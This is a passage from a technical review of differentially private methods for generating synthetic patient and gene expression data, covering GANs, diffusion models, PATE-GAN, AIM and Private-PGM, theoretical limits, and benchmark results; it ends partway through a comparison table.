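Chen and colleagues explain that protecting only the decoder is not enough, even if the hospital deletes the encoder after training. If the encoder trains without noise, its weights depend on every patient's data. The latent variables that it computes for patient A then depend partly on patient B, and the decoder trains on those latent variables. Clipping A's gradient does not limit B's influence on it. The hospital can either add noise to the encoder as well or treat every decoder update as if it used all the patients, but then it loses the privacy benefit of random batches.

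Training a differentially private language model for clinical notes also requires adding noise to every network update. Chen and colleagues warn that a privacy guarantee for text can cover a word fragment, a sentence or a whole document, and that these offer very different levels of protection.

### Noise in a GAN

In a generative adversarial network, only the discriminator sees real patients, so only the discriminator needs DP-SGD. The generator learns from a gradient that is the product of two factors:

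(change in the discriminator's score per change in the synthetic record) × (change in the synthetic record per change in the generator's weights).

The first factor depends on the discriminator's weights, which are already differentially private, and the second depends only on the generator. Neither requires further access to the patient data, so by the post-processing property the generator can train without added noise or further privacy loss. Chen and colleagues trace this design to Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, who proposed it for medical data in 2017.

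Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten (2020), in *DP-CGAN*, describe a version that also generates a label for each record. At every step it clips the discriminator's gradients on real and synthetic records separately, sums them and adds noise. Clipping them separately gives more control over how strongly the real records influence the update. An ordinary optimiser then updates the generator, and training stops once the privacy budget is used up. Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, applied DP-SGD to the discriminator of CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, and called the result DP-CTGAN.

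The design's weakness is that the noise affects only one of the two competing networks, the discriminator. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) attributes the poor results of early DP-GANs to this imbalance, because the noisy discriminator becomes too weak relative to the generator to provide useful feedback. Updating the discriminator several times for each generator update helps, as do larger batches. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of record, and Dockhorn and colleagues suspect that clipping and noise make this worse.

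Other methods train the discriminator without noise and add noise to the signal it sends to the generator. This keeps the discriminator accurate, but the hospital must never publish it. According to Chen and colleagues, each synthetic record in a batch counts as a separate use of the noise mechanism, so the privacy budget runs out faster.

### Noise in a diffusion model

Training a diffusion model with DP involves two kinds of noise. DP-SGD adds the privacy noise to the gradients of the denoising network. The usual diffusion noise, which is added to the patient records, offers no privacy guarantee.

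Dockhorn and colleagues were the first to train diffusion models this way, and they give several reasons why these models suit DP better than GANs do. The network solves an ordinary regression problem, predicting the clean record from the blurred one, without a second network to keep in balance. Each denoising step is also a simpler function than the one-step mapping from random numbers to a finished record that a GAN has to learn. Their networks had only about 1.8 million parameters, while the best non-private model for a comparable dataset had over 100 million. They used batches of 2,048 to 4,096 examples. With 1.75 million parameters, B = 4,096 and σ = 1, the noise in an update would be about 0.32C long.

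Dockhorn and colleagues also reduced the randomness that comes from the diffusion noise. In non-private training, each update uses one random noise level per record, and the resulting errors average out over a very large number of updates. DP training can't run that many updates, so they made K copies of each record with different diffusion noise, averaged the losses and clipped the single resulting gradient. The patient still contributes one vector no longer than C, so the privacy loss is the same for any K, though a larger K requires more computation.

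On MNIST at ε = 1, raising K from 1 to 32 lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the difference between real and synthetic images, from 76.9 to 34.8. The gains levelled off at around K = 32.

The choice of diffusion noise levels matters most when ε is small. At ε = 0.2, a classifier trained on synthetic digits reached 84.4% accuracy when the generator's training concentrated on heavily blurred images, which show only coarse shapes. With the setting that worked best at larger ε, accuracy was only 49.2%. When the privacy budget is small, it apparently works better to train the network on outlines at the expense of detail. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) describes later variants that start from a network pretrained on public images.

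### PATE-GAN: noisy votes

PATE-GAN makes its discriminator differentially private with Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) instead of DP-SGD. In PATE, several models vote on an answer, and only a noisy version of the vote is released.

The hospital divides its patients into separate groups and trains one "teacher" discriminator on each group, without adding noise. The generator produces synthetic records, and each teacher votes on whether each record is real or fake. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts and gives each record the label with the higher noisy count. A "student" discriminator learns from the synthetic records and these labels, and the generator learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. The teachers, student and generator train together over many rounds.

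Each patient belongs to one group, so they can change at most one teacher's vote. Suppose nine of ten teachers call a synthetic record real. Without a certain patient, the vote might have been eight to two, but moderate noise makes these two cases hard to tell apart, and the label would very probably be "real" in both. The noise could more easily reverse a vote of six to four.

The privacy loss is smaller when the teachers agree, and calculating ε from their actual votes can reflect this. However, an ε calculated this way depends on the patients' data, so it needs extra protection before publication, as Chen and colleagues note.

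The student is never trained on real records, so it learns only about the kinds of record the generator already produces. If the early synthetic records are so poor that every teacher rejects them all, the student learns little about how to improve them. In a small study, dividing the patients also leaves each teacher with little data. With 1,000 patients and ten teachers, each teacher learns from only 100 patients. Using fewer teachers would give each one more data but make the vote less resistant to noise. Rosenblatt and colleagues also adapted the method to CTGAN, under the name PATE-CTGAN.

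### Methods based on noisy counts

The main alternatives to neural networks start with marginals, which are tables that count how many patients have each combination of values for a small set of variables, such as one SNP and a diagnosis. Each patient falls into exactly one cell, so adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1. The sensitivity is therefore 1 whatever the size of the table, and the hospital can publish the whole table with the same privacy loss as publishing a single cell.

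A table of counts for two SNPs has 9 cells, and a table for ten SNPs has 59,049. With 1,000 patients, nearly all the cells in the larger table would be empty, and the noise would obscure the counts in the rest. Marginal-based methods therefore choose several small tables, add noise to them and combine them into a full set of records. Continuous variables, such as gene expression, first have to be divided into a few ranges.

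**Private-PGM** carries out the last of these tasks. It comes from *Graphical-model based estimation and inference for differential privacy* (2019) and takes any collection of noisy tables as its input. The tables usually contradict each other, for example by implying different numbers of patients, and some counts may be negative. Private-PGM looks for a probability distribution p over complete records that fits them best, by minimising

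Σ (1/σᵢ) · ‖Mᵢ(p) − yᵢ‖²,

where yᵢ is the i-th noisy table, σᵢ is its noise level and Mᵢ(p) is the same table computed from p.

Many distributions may fit the tables equally well. Among the best-fitting distributions, Private-PGM chooses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no relationships beyond those needed to fit the tables. This distribution is a graphical model, a product of factors with one factor for each measured set of variables. Private-PGM then generates records from it.

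Fitting the tables together can also remove some of the noise. In an example from *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021), fitting reduced the total error over all cells from about 251 to 213 in one noisy table and from about 295 to 272 in another. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy tables. Memory limits which pairs can be measured. The model stays small if the measured pairs form a chain or a tree, but if they include every pair among 30 SNPs, it has to cover all 3³⁰ (about 200 trillion) combinations.

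**PrivBayes**, from 2014, uses a Bayesian network, which orders the variables and links each one to a few earlier variables, called its parents. The algorithm uses part of its privacy budget to choose parents that are strongly related to each variable. It then adds noise to the table of counts for each variable and its parents, and converts the noisy counts to conditional probabilities. To generate a patient, it draws each variable in order, given the values of its parents. If the parents of diagnosis are age and sex, for example, it draws those two first and then draws a diagnosis from the noisy proportions for that age and sex.

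McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) point out in *AIM* that PrivBayes measures fewer and smaller tables when the budget is small. But it chooses all its tables before measuring any, so it can't correct a poor choice. It also uses the replace-one definition of neighbouring datasets. Replacing a patient can change two cells, which raises the sensitivity from 1 to √2.

**AIM** (Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism) chooses tables one at a time and uses Private-PGM to combine them. The user first lists the tables that the synthetic data should reproduce well, called the workload. AIM then works as follows:

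1. Measure each variable on its own with noise, and fit a first model that treats the variables as independent.
2. Give every candidate table a score for how much measuring it should improve the model.
3. Choose a table at random, with probabilities that strongly favour high scores.
4. Add Gaussian noise to its counts.
5. Refit the model to all the noisy tables so far.
6. If the model hardly changed, halve the noise for the next round and make the choice of table more precise.
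7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then generate the records.

The choice in step 3 must be random because the best table depends on the patients, and *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024) warns that choosing it openly could leak information. AIM uses the exponential mechanism, which chooses each table with probability proportional to e^(ε × score / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one patient can change a score. AIM uses about 10% of its privacy budget to choose tables and 90% to measure them.

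The score of a table with n cells is

weight × (current error − 0.8 · σ · n),

where the weight reflects how much the table overlaps with the workload. The current error is the total difference between the real counts and the model's counts, and 0.8σn is the error that the noise itself would cause. Suppose σ = 20. For a pair of SNPs with 9 cells, the noise would add an error of about 144, so measuring the pair is worthwhile if the model is currently off by 400. For three SNPs with 27 cells, the noise would add about 431, and the same table of 400 errors would get a negative score. As σ falls in later rounds, larger tables become worth measuring.

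AIM also excludes any table that would make the model larger than a set limit, which is 80 megabytes by default. McKenna and colleagues use the noisy measurements to derive limits on the error of each table in the workload, so users can see which results to distrust without using more of the privacy budget. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for synthetic driving data, adopted AIM because it had performed best in an earlier benchmark.

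### What a method based on counts keeps and loses

An example dataset has 1,000 patients and three yes-or-no variables: whether the patient carries a variant, whether a certain gene is highly active, and whether the patient has a disease. Half of the patients carry the variant. The gene is highly active in 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. The disease affects 70% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, whether or not the gene is highly active.

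Suppose that a hospital measures two tables, variant with gene activity and gene activity with disease. With noise of standard deviation 10 in each cell, both tables together cost an ε of about 0.55 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Private-PGM fits a model in which the variant and the disease are related only through gene activity. Ignoring the noise, it gives these results:

| Variant | Gene activity | Patients | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
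|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 400 | 280 | 232 |
| Yes | Low | 100 | 70 | 22 |
| No | High | 100 | 10 | 58 |
| No | Low | 400 | 40 | 88 |

The synthetic data reproduces both measured tables. It has 290 cases among patients with high gene activity and 110 among those with low activity, as the real data does. But the disease affects 51% of carriers and 29% of non-carriers, so the link with the variant is much weaker than in the real data. A researcher who compared patients with the same gene activity would find that the variant had no effect and wrongly conclude that the gene's activity explained the disease.

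AIM would probably correct this if the workload included the missing pair, variant and disease. The model's table for that pair is off by a total of 384, while measuring it would add an error of only about 32. Once the model includes the measured table, it reproduces all the real proportions apart from noise.

Measuring every pair of variables can still miss patterns that involve three. For example, if half of patients carry each of two variants, independently, and a disease affects exactly those who carry one variant but not both, then half of patients have the disease whether or not they carry a given variant. Each pair of variables is independent, so a model fitted to pairs would generate patients whose disease was unrelated to either variant. The pattern appears only in the 8-cell table of all three variables. A neural network has no such fixed limit on the patterns it can represent,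 but it must still learn them from noisy gradients.

### The methods side by side

RON-Gauss is another method without a neural network and handles continuous data directly. *Towards Biologically Plausible and Private Gene Expression Data Generation* (Chen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. For each disease class, it scales every patient's record to the same length and computes a noisy mean. It then projects the records onto a small number of random directions, where they tend to follow a bell curve, and adds noise to their covariance matrix. Finally, it draws new points from that bell curve and maps them back to the original variables.

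| Method | Where the noise enters | Data it handles | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-VAE | Every update of the encoder and decoder | Continuous or mixed tables, images | Blurred records that lack fine detail |
| DP-GAN | Every update of the discriminator | Continuous or mixed tables, images | Unbalanced training and mode collapse |
| DP diffusion | Every update of the denoising network | Mainly images | Loss of detail at small ε; needs large batches and much computation |
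| PATE-GAN | The teachers' vote counts | Mainly tables | Too few patients per teacher |
| Private-PGM | Counts in tables chosen beforehand | Categories, or numbers divided into ranges | Loss of relationships outside the tables; too much memory if many tables overlap |
| PrivBayes | The choice of parents, then the counts | Categories, or numbers divided into ranges | Poor links that it can't correct later |
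| AIM | The choice of each table, then its counts | Categories, or numbers divided into ranges | Loss of complex patterns and of relationships outside the workload |
| RON-Gauss | The mean and covariance of each class | Continuous | Loss of any pattern that a bell curve can't represent |

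## Why do many variables and few patients make it hard?

DP requires more noise when a release contains more variables, and that noise matters more when there are fewer patients. A list of allele frequencies, the kind of table that Homer and colleagues attacked, shows both effects.

### Noise on allele frequencies

Suppose a consortium wants to publish how common one allele is at each of L SNPs among n people. It counts the copies, adds Gaussian noise to every count, and divides by 2n, the total number of copies. The noise follows from three steps:

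1. One person contributes at most 2 copies at each SNP. Adding or removing that person therefore moves the whole list of counts by a distance of at most √(2² + 2² + … + 2²) = 2√L. This distance is called the L2 sensitivity.
2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian mechanism multiplies the sensitivity by √(2 ln 125,000) = 4.84, so the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 9.69√L.
3. Dividing by 2n gives 4.84√L/n for each frequency.

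| SNPs | People | Noise on each count | Noise on each frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,504 | 306 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,504 | 9,690 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 9,690 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 SNPs and the 2,504 people of the 1000 Genomes Project, an allele with a true frequency of 0.3 would look fairly common, but one with a frequency of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from noise. With a million SNPs and the same number of people, the noise would be wider than the range from 0 to 1. For a true frequency of 0.3, about four out of five noisy values would be negative or above 1. Reducing the error to 0.01 for a million SNPs would take half a million people.

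This formula gives slightly higher figures than necessary. The tighter accounting used in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2025) lowers all three by about a sixth, but they are still too high.

Any study also has sampling error, because its participants are a chance selection from the population. For an allele with a frequency of 0.3, that error is about 0.006 with 2,504 people, so the privacy noise in the 1,000-SNP example is nine times as large. In the example with half a million people, the noise is 21 times the sampling error. The two become equal at roughly 220 people per SNP, or 220 million people for a million SNPs.

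The noise has to grow with √L, where L is the number of SNPs, because the strength of an attack like that of Homer and colleagues also grows with √L. The same arithmetic applies to gene expression. If the expression of each of 20,000 genes is scaled from 0 to 1, the noise on each gene's average across 1,000 patients is about 0.69.

Correlations are even harder to measure because there are so many of them. A thousand SNPs form 499,500 pairs, and each person falls into one cell of each pair's table. Measuring every pair at ε = 1 would add noise of about 3,400 people to each cell, more than the 2,504 people in the dataset. Measuring only the 999 pairs of adjacent SNPs would reduce the noise to about 150 people per cell.

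### How accurate can any method be?

In the worst case, no differentially private (DP) method can avoid this noise in allele frequencies. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, give the best possible error for d separate yes-or-no variables as proportional to √(d · ln(1/δ))/(nε), the same form as in the example. With δ = 0, it is proportional to d/(nε), which is much worse when d is large. The limit also applies to neural networks, because anyone can count allele frequencies in synthetic records, and a DP generator that always reproduced them more accurately would contradict the theorem.

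For larger sets of questions, let |F| be the number of counts that the synthetic data should reproduce, and |D| the number of different records that could exist. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables, |D| is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best possible worst-case error is the smallest of three quantities, given here without constants and factors that depend on δ:

| Bound | Error grows like | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible records | √(\|D\| · ln\|F\|) / (nε) | The table has very few columns |
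| Few counts | √\|F\| / (nε) | The synthetic data has to match only a few counts |
| Few patients | √( √(ln\|D\|) · ln\|F\| / (nε) ) | There are many counts for each patient |

The few-patients bound grows slowly with the number of counts. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, moving from all pairs to all triples raises the number of counts from 2 million to 1.3 billion. This multiplies the few-counts bound by 26 but the few-patients bound by only about 1.2. However, the few-patients bound is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving the error takes four times as many patients.

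A method called private multiplicative weights comes close to this bound. It starts from a distribution in which every possible record is equally likely. In each round, it uses a little of the privacy budget to find a count for which the current distribution is badly wrong, then shifts probability towards or away from the records that affect that count. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables and the target error, and hardly at all on the number of counts. Counts that are already accurate use almost none of the privacy budget.

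The standard version stores a probability for every possible record, and 1,000 binary variables allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, a number with 302 digits. According to Ghazi and colleagues, all known algorithms that reach the best error for arbitrary sets of counts take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### The hardness result

This difficulty is probably inherent in the problem. Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, proved that no efficient DP algorithm can take every possible yes-or-no dataset and return synthetic records that approximately preserve all its two-way marginals, the tables for each pair of variables. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the dataset's size. An older algorithm by Barak and colleagues can produce such records, but Ullman and Vadhan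 note that its running time grows with 2^d, where d is the number of variables.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Dwork and colleagues introduced the underlying idea in 2009. They imagined a dataset in which every row is a message with a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Synthetic data that preserves the share of valid signatures has to contain some valid signatures. An efficient generator can't forge new ones, so it has to copy real rows, which violates DP. As *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) explains, that argument needed artificial queries built around the signature scheme. Ullman and Vadhan encoded the signatures so that the argument works with ordinary two-way marginals.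 The 2026 paper extends such hardness results to continuous data.

Adding noise to every two-way table is quick, and with enough patients the noisy tables are accurate. But producing one set of records that agrees with all of them can take impossibly long.

### What a worst case means for patient data

The theorem shows that every efficient method fails on some dataset, but its proof uses datasets of digital signatures, which hospital tables do not resemble. A particular method may or may not fail on a particular hospital's data. The theorem also does not specify how many variables are too many.

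Efficient algorithms exist for slightly easier versions of the problem. *Private sampling* (2021) cites one that preserves most marginals, including those of more than two variables, and another that works on typical data instead of the worst data. But preserving most marginals may not be good enough for medical research. A generator that preserves 99% of the pairs among 1,000 SNPs still gets about 5,000 wrong, which could include the pair a researcher cares about.

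Ghazi and colleagues show more precisely which sets of counts are tractable. They draw a graph connecting each count to its variables and measure the graph's treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and rises as the graph becomes less tree-like. Their algorithms reach the best possible error in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth, but only polynomially with the number of variables and counts.

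One of the two algorithms starts from noisy counts and looks for a distribution over records that minimizes the largest disagreement with them. Written out directly, this problem has one unknown for each possible record. An equivalent "dual" problem has only two unknowns per count, but one constraint for each possible record. The algorithm works through the graph piece by piece to check whether a proposed solution breaks any constraint, so it never has to list them all. The other algorithm is a version of private multiplicative weights that draws sample records when it needs them instead of storing every record's probability.

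Several useful structures have low treewidth:

- **Pairs along a tree or chain.** The treewidth stays constant however many variables there are. Tables of adjacent SNPs are an example.
- **Separate blocks.** The treewidth equals the size of a block. For 1,000 variables in blocks of ten, the exponential factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.
- **Hierarchies.** The treewidth is at most the number of levels. The US Census Bureau relied on such a structure, with geographical areas nested inside larger ones.

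A graph connecting every pair of 1,000 variables has a treewidth of about 1,000, which is far too large to be practical. This suggests that linkage disequilibrium (LD), which is mostly between nearby variants, should be easier to reproduce than co-expression, where a gene may be correlated with thousands of others.

Low treewidth reduces computing time more than it reduces noise. Allele frequencies on their own have a treewidth of 1, yet the lowest possible error for a million SNPs and 2,504 people is still far too large.

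Public data may help reduce the noise. In *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation*, Vithana, Jung and colleagues (2026) consider a histogram with one bin for each possible record. Ordinary methods add noise to every bin, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of bins. Their method, PubMix, mixes the private histogram with a fixed distribution based on public data and draws a limited number of records from the mixture. Replacing one person changes at most two bins, and a method that releases only a few records can take advantage of this to use less noise. However, the consortium must fix the number of records in advance, since a larger release needs a larger share of the public distribution.

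### Graphical models against neural networks

Graphical models such as PrivBayes and AIM divide the privacy budget among tables of counts, so every extra column leaves less for each table. The noise in DP-SGD depends more on the number of updates and network parameters than on the number of columns, so neural networks trained with it might work better on datasets with many columns.

Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro (2023) tested this on a large scale in *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models*. The graphical models were PrivBayes and MST. MST, the method from *Winning the NIST Contest*, measures each variable alone and then enough pairs to connect all the variables in a tree. The neural networks were PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN, a Wasserstein GAN trained with DP-SGD. A baseline called Independent measured each variable separately and ignored all correlations.

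Ganev and colleagues used ten datasets, with up to 1,024 columns and about 465,000 rows, and trained generators without DP and with ε values from 0.01 to 10,000. For each setting, they trained a generator five times and drew five synthetic datasets from each one, for a total of about 21,000 generators and 105,000 synthetic datasets. They kept the generators' default settings and dropped any generator that took more than an hour to train.

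| Generator | More rows | More columns | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | Usually better | Steadily worse; too slow beyond 256 | Usually better |
| MST | Better single-variable distributions, but often worse links between variables | Classification close to guessing at 128 in one test; too slow beyond that | Usually better, but with 4,000 rows or fewer some noise beat none |
| DP-WGAN | Unpredictable; needed 4,000 to 16,000 rows to be of any use | Classification close to guessing from 256 in one test | Best classification results only without DP |
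| PATE-GAN | Little change in most tests | Worse on simulated data, better on images | Little change above 0.1 in several tests |

MST's decline with more rows is odd, since extra rows should reduce the effect of the noise. Ganev and colleagues suggest that MST overfits the tables it measures. The Census dataset has 41 columns, which form 820 pairs, and MST measured about 41 of them. With more data, it reproduced single-variable distributions more closely but pairs of variables less closely. PrivBayes, which modelled 120 links in the same data, declined less.

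The graphical models were better at reproducing simple statistics. In one simulated dataset, adjacent columns had a correlation of 0.5, but PATE-GAN produced correlations of about 0.3. MST came closest to the true statistics overall. PrivBayes was the only generator that clearly separated six clusters from columns of pure noise, and it needed an ε of 10 or more to do so.

PATE-GAN did better at classification. One task was to predict which people in the Census data earned over $50,000. Only 6.2% did, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 93.8% of the time. The F1 score is more informative than accuracy here because it combines the share of high earners the model identifies with the share of its "yes" predictions that are correct. PATE-GAN's average F1 was more than twice that of the graphical models, and with at least 8,000 training rows, it was the only generator whose F1 stayed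 near 0.35. It also beat MST on single-variable distributions when there were at most 4,000 rows and ε was below 1.

These wins are modest in absolute terms, since an F1 of 0.35 is poor. On handwritten-digit images, no generator approached the 0.9 accuracy that real data gave. PATE-GAN reached about 0.8 with larger images, but so did MST with images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Reducing the number of variables beforehand may therefore achieve as much as switching to a neural network. The column limits also reflect the one-hour cut-off on a machine without a graphics processor, so they are practical limits specific to that set-up.

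### Do newer benchmarks agree?

On ordinary tables, graphical models have a clearer lead in newer benchmarks. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on five tables at ε = 0.2, 1 and 5, with the same data preparation for each. AIM and PrivMRF, a similar graphical model, performed best. On a table of bank customers at ε = 1, classifiers trained on AIM's synthetic data had an average F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for real data. GEM and DP-MERF, which train networks to match noisy statistics, reached 0.56 and 0.57.

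TabDDPM, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD, scored 0.47. It scored the same at ε = 0.2 and ε = 5, so a larger privacy budget made no difference. Its training loss did not converge properly. Chen, Li and colleagues note that DP diffusion models work well on images, but suspect they are less suited to tables because exact values matter more in tables.

AIM's weakness was its running time. On a particle physics dataset, it took 18 minutes when each numerical variable had 100 ranges and 690 minutes when each had 18 or fewer. Having fewer ranges made the tables of counts smaller, so it was worthwhile for AIM to measure more of them. The variables in the resulting model were more interconnected, which increased its treewidth and made it slower to run.

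Chen, Gong and Wang looked directly at how correlations affect the comparison. They built MargNet, which chooses and measures pairs of variables in much the same way as AIM, but trains a neural network to generate records that match the noisy tables. Training uses only those tables, so it can run for any number of updates without further privacy loss. They then measured the average distance between the two-variable tables of real and synthetic data. Lower is better:

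| Dataset | Rows | Columns | ε | AIM | MargNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 32,384 | 15 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Adult (census) | 32,384 | 15 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Simulated, all pairs correlated at 0.8 | 80,000 | 30 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.198 |
| Simulated, all pairs correlated at 0.8 | 80,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.161 | 0.132 |
| Simulated, all pairs correlated at 0.8 | 160,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.163 | 0.121 |

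AIM does well on the Adult data because most pairs of variables are only weakly related, or related through a third variable, so it can infer their relationships without measuring them. In an example from *Winning the NIST Contest*, a graphical model recovered the relationship between sex and schooling from their separate links with labour-force status. Such inferences fail when all the variables are strongly correlated. On the simulated data with 30 columns, AIM could include only about a fifth of the pairs, while MargNet included all of them. In a separate test at ε = 10, the gap between the two methods became noticeable once the correlation between variables reached about 0.3. MargNet also outperformed AIM on real data from body-worn motion sensors when ε was 5 or more.

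This supports Ganev and colleagues' general claim that neural networks can do best on complex data, but not their case for PATE-GAN. They had not tested AIM, as Chen, Gong and Wang point out. Both newer benchmarks excluded PATE-GAN because of earlier results, so none of these studies compared it directly with AIM. The neural network that beat AIM was also not trained with DP-SGD. DP-CTGAN, which was, produced nearly useless data on ordinary tables at ε of 5 or less, although it did best on the simulated data at ε of 0.2 or less. Chen, Gong and Wang attribute the latter result to how the other methods divided continuous variables into ranges when the privacy budget was tiny.

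Other recent work still treats count-based methods as the default. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues conclude in *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) that these methods often remain more effective under DP, but add that systematic comparisons with diffusion and language models were missing. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a study of fairness, chose count-based methods because neural networks often struggle with tables that mix variable types.

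MargNet's clear wins came on datasets with at least 80,000 rows and at an ε of 5 or more, conditions few medical studies can match. None of these comparisons included a dataset with more columns than rows, which is typical of gene expression studies.

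## Does it work for gene expression data?

Two large comparisons, published in 2024 and 2026, tested DP generators on data from about 1,000 genes. The best DP methods produced data that could train a model to recognise a patient's disease, but the data lost most of the relationships between genes.

### Differential expression and co-expression

Biologists use expression data for more than recognising diseases. Both comparisons also used two standard biological analyses as tests.

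Differential expression is a difference in a gene's activity between two groups, such as two types of cancer. Both research teams looked for it with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks patients by the gene's activity and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test does not assume that the values follow a bell curve. The teams ran it on the real data and then on the synthetic data. Here, the recovery rate is the share of genes flagged in the real data that the test also flags in the synthetic data. The false alarm rate is the share of genes not flagged in the real data that the test flags in the synthetic data.

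Co-expression is correlation between the activity levels of two genes across samples. Genes involved in the same process, such as fighting a bacterial infection, tend to switch on together. Analysts calculate the correlation r for every pair of genes, keep the pairs above a threshold, and treat them as links in a network. A group of closely linked genes is called a module. A network built from synthetic data can miss real links or add false ones.

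### The first systematic test

Chen and colleagues ran the 2024 comparison on bulk RNA-seq data from 1,181 blood samples. Of these, 508 came from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and 634 were classed as "Other", which combined healthy people and patients with other diseases. The remaining 39 covered three rarer leukaemias (12, 13 and 14 samples). From more than 12,000 genes, the team kept 958 "landmark" genes, which an earlier project had selected because their activity can be used to estimate that of about 20,000 others.

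They trained five generators: a VAE and a GAN with DP-SGD, RON-Gauss, Private-PGM, and PrivSyn. Like Private-PGM, PrivSyn measures noisy tables, but it then edits a random dataset until it matches them. For these two methods, they divided each gene's values into four equal groups. They measured one table for each gene alone and one for each gene together with the diagnosis, but none for pairs of genes. They trained every generator without DP and with ε from 5 to 100. They did not go below 5 because the models gave no reasonable results there.

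Results on the usual test of utility looked encouraging. At ε = 5, classifiers trained on synthetic data from Private-PGM, PrivSyn and RON-Gauss lost less than 7.4% of the accuracy achieved with real data.

However, 1,142 of the 1,181 samples fall into two classes. A classifier that recognised those two perfectly and missed every patient with one of the three rarer leukaemias would still be right 96.7% of the time, close to the accuracy of about 98% obtained with real data. High accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that a classifier can recognise the rarer leukaemias.

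The biological tests gave much worse results:

| Generator | Differential expression without DP | Differential expression with DP | Co-expression (all positive correlations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Recovery above 75% | About 50% at ε = 100, falling further at smaller ε | Most links kept without DP; with DP, false links more than doubled |
| PrivSyn | Recovery close to perfect | Worse than Private-PGM at ε of 50 or less | About half the links kept, with or without DP |
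| Private-PGM | Low recovery, almost no false alarms | Best recovery at ε of 50 or less, but up to 35% false alarms | About half the links kept, with or without DP |
| RON-Gauss | Low recovery | About 30%, with nearly as many false alarms at small ε | More false links than true ones with DP |
| GAN | Very low recovery | Below 20% | Fewer true links and more false ones than the VAE |

Biologists usually look for correlations above 0.7. Only the VAE produced any that strong, apart from one run of the GAN without DP. Nearly half of the VAE's strong correlations were false even without DP, and adding DP created many more false ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that no DP method captured the biology accurately.

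Private-PGM's recovery rate rose slightly as ε fell, but so did its false alarms. A lower ε adds more noise to the tables, which creates spurious differences between classes, and some of these happen to match real ones.

The differential expression result is a somewhat harsh measure of the generators, because nine of the ten pairs of classes include a leukaemia with only 12 to 14 samples. The average recovery rate therefore depends mostly on the rare classes, while the classification accuracy depends mostly on the common ones. Neither measures how well the synthetic data would support a comparison between acute myeloid leukaemia and the "Other" class. Small class sizes are less likely to explain the co-expression result, because that analysis pools all the samples.

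How well the models reproduced gene module activity in each disease also depended on the number of samples. At ε of 20 or less, Private-PGM still reproduced the patterns of the two large classes but lost those of the small ones. The VAE preserved the patterns of some classes at ε = 50 and 100, but gradually lost them at lower values.

DP did stop the attacks the team tried. They attacked the VAE because it had generally performed best. Without DP, the attack's AUC was 0.949 with access to the model itself and 0.614 with access only to its output. At ε = 100, it was about 0.52 in both cases, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

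### The CAMDA challenge

The Critical Assessment of Massive Data Analysis (CAMDA) is an annual set of contests in computational biology. In 2025 it included a Health Privacy Challenge, in which "blue teams" generated synthetic expression data and "red teams" tried to work out whose data had gone into it. The organisers received no valid red-team entries for bulk data, so they ran the attacks themselves.

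The resulting comparison is the most thorough so far. In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026) tested 11 methods on 978 landmark genes, using two cohorts from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. The smaller cohort has 1,094 patients with five subtypes of breast cancer, and the larger has 5,222 patients with 12 types of cancer from ten tissues. The team set aside 824 patients from the larger cohort as reference data for the attacks and used the other 4,398 to train and test the generators.

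Only three of the 11 methods had a formal DP guarantee: a VAE, Private-PGM (which they call DP-PGM) and DP-CTGAN. Two other methods added noise but had no such guarantee. The diffusion model used DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.00001, which is far too small to protect anyone.

One of the methods without DP was a multivariate normal model, which has no neural network. For each type of cancer, it calculates the average activity of every gene and the covariance of every pair of genes, then draws synthetic patients from a multivariate normal distribution with those values.

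The table compares this model with the VAE and the two better DP methods. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the breast cancer cohort and the second for the larger one. Relative F1 is the F1 score of a classifier trained on synthetic data, divided by the F1 score of one trained on real data. "Shared top genes" is the overlap between the two classifiers' most important genes. Coverage is the share of real test patients who have a synthetic record at least as close to them as their fifth-nearest real neighbour.

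| Measure | VAE | VAE with DP, ε = 4 | DP-PGM, ε = 4 | Multivariate normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
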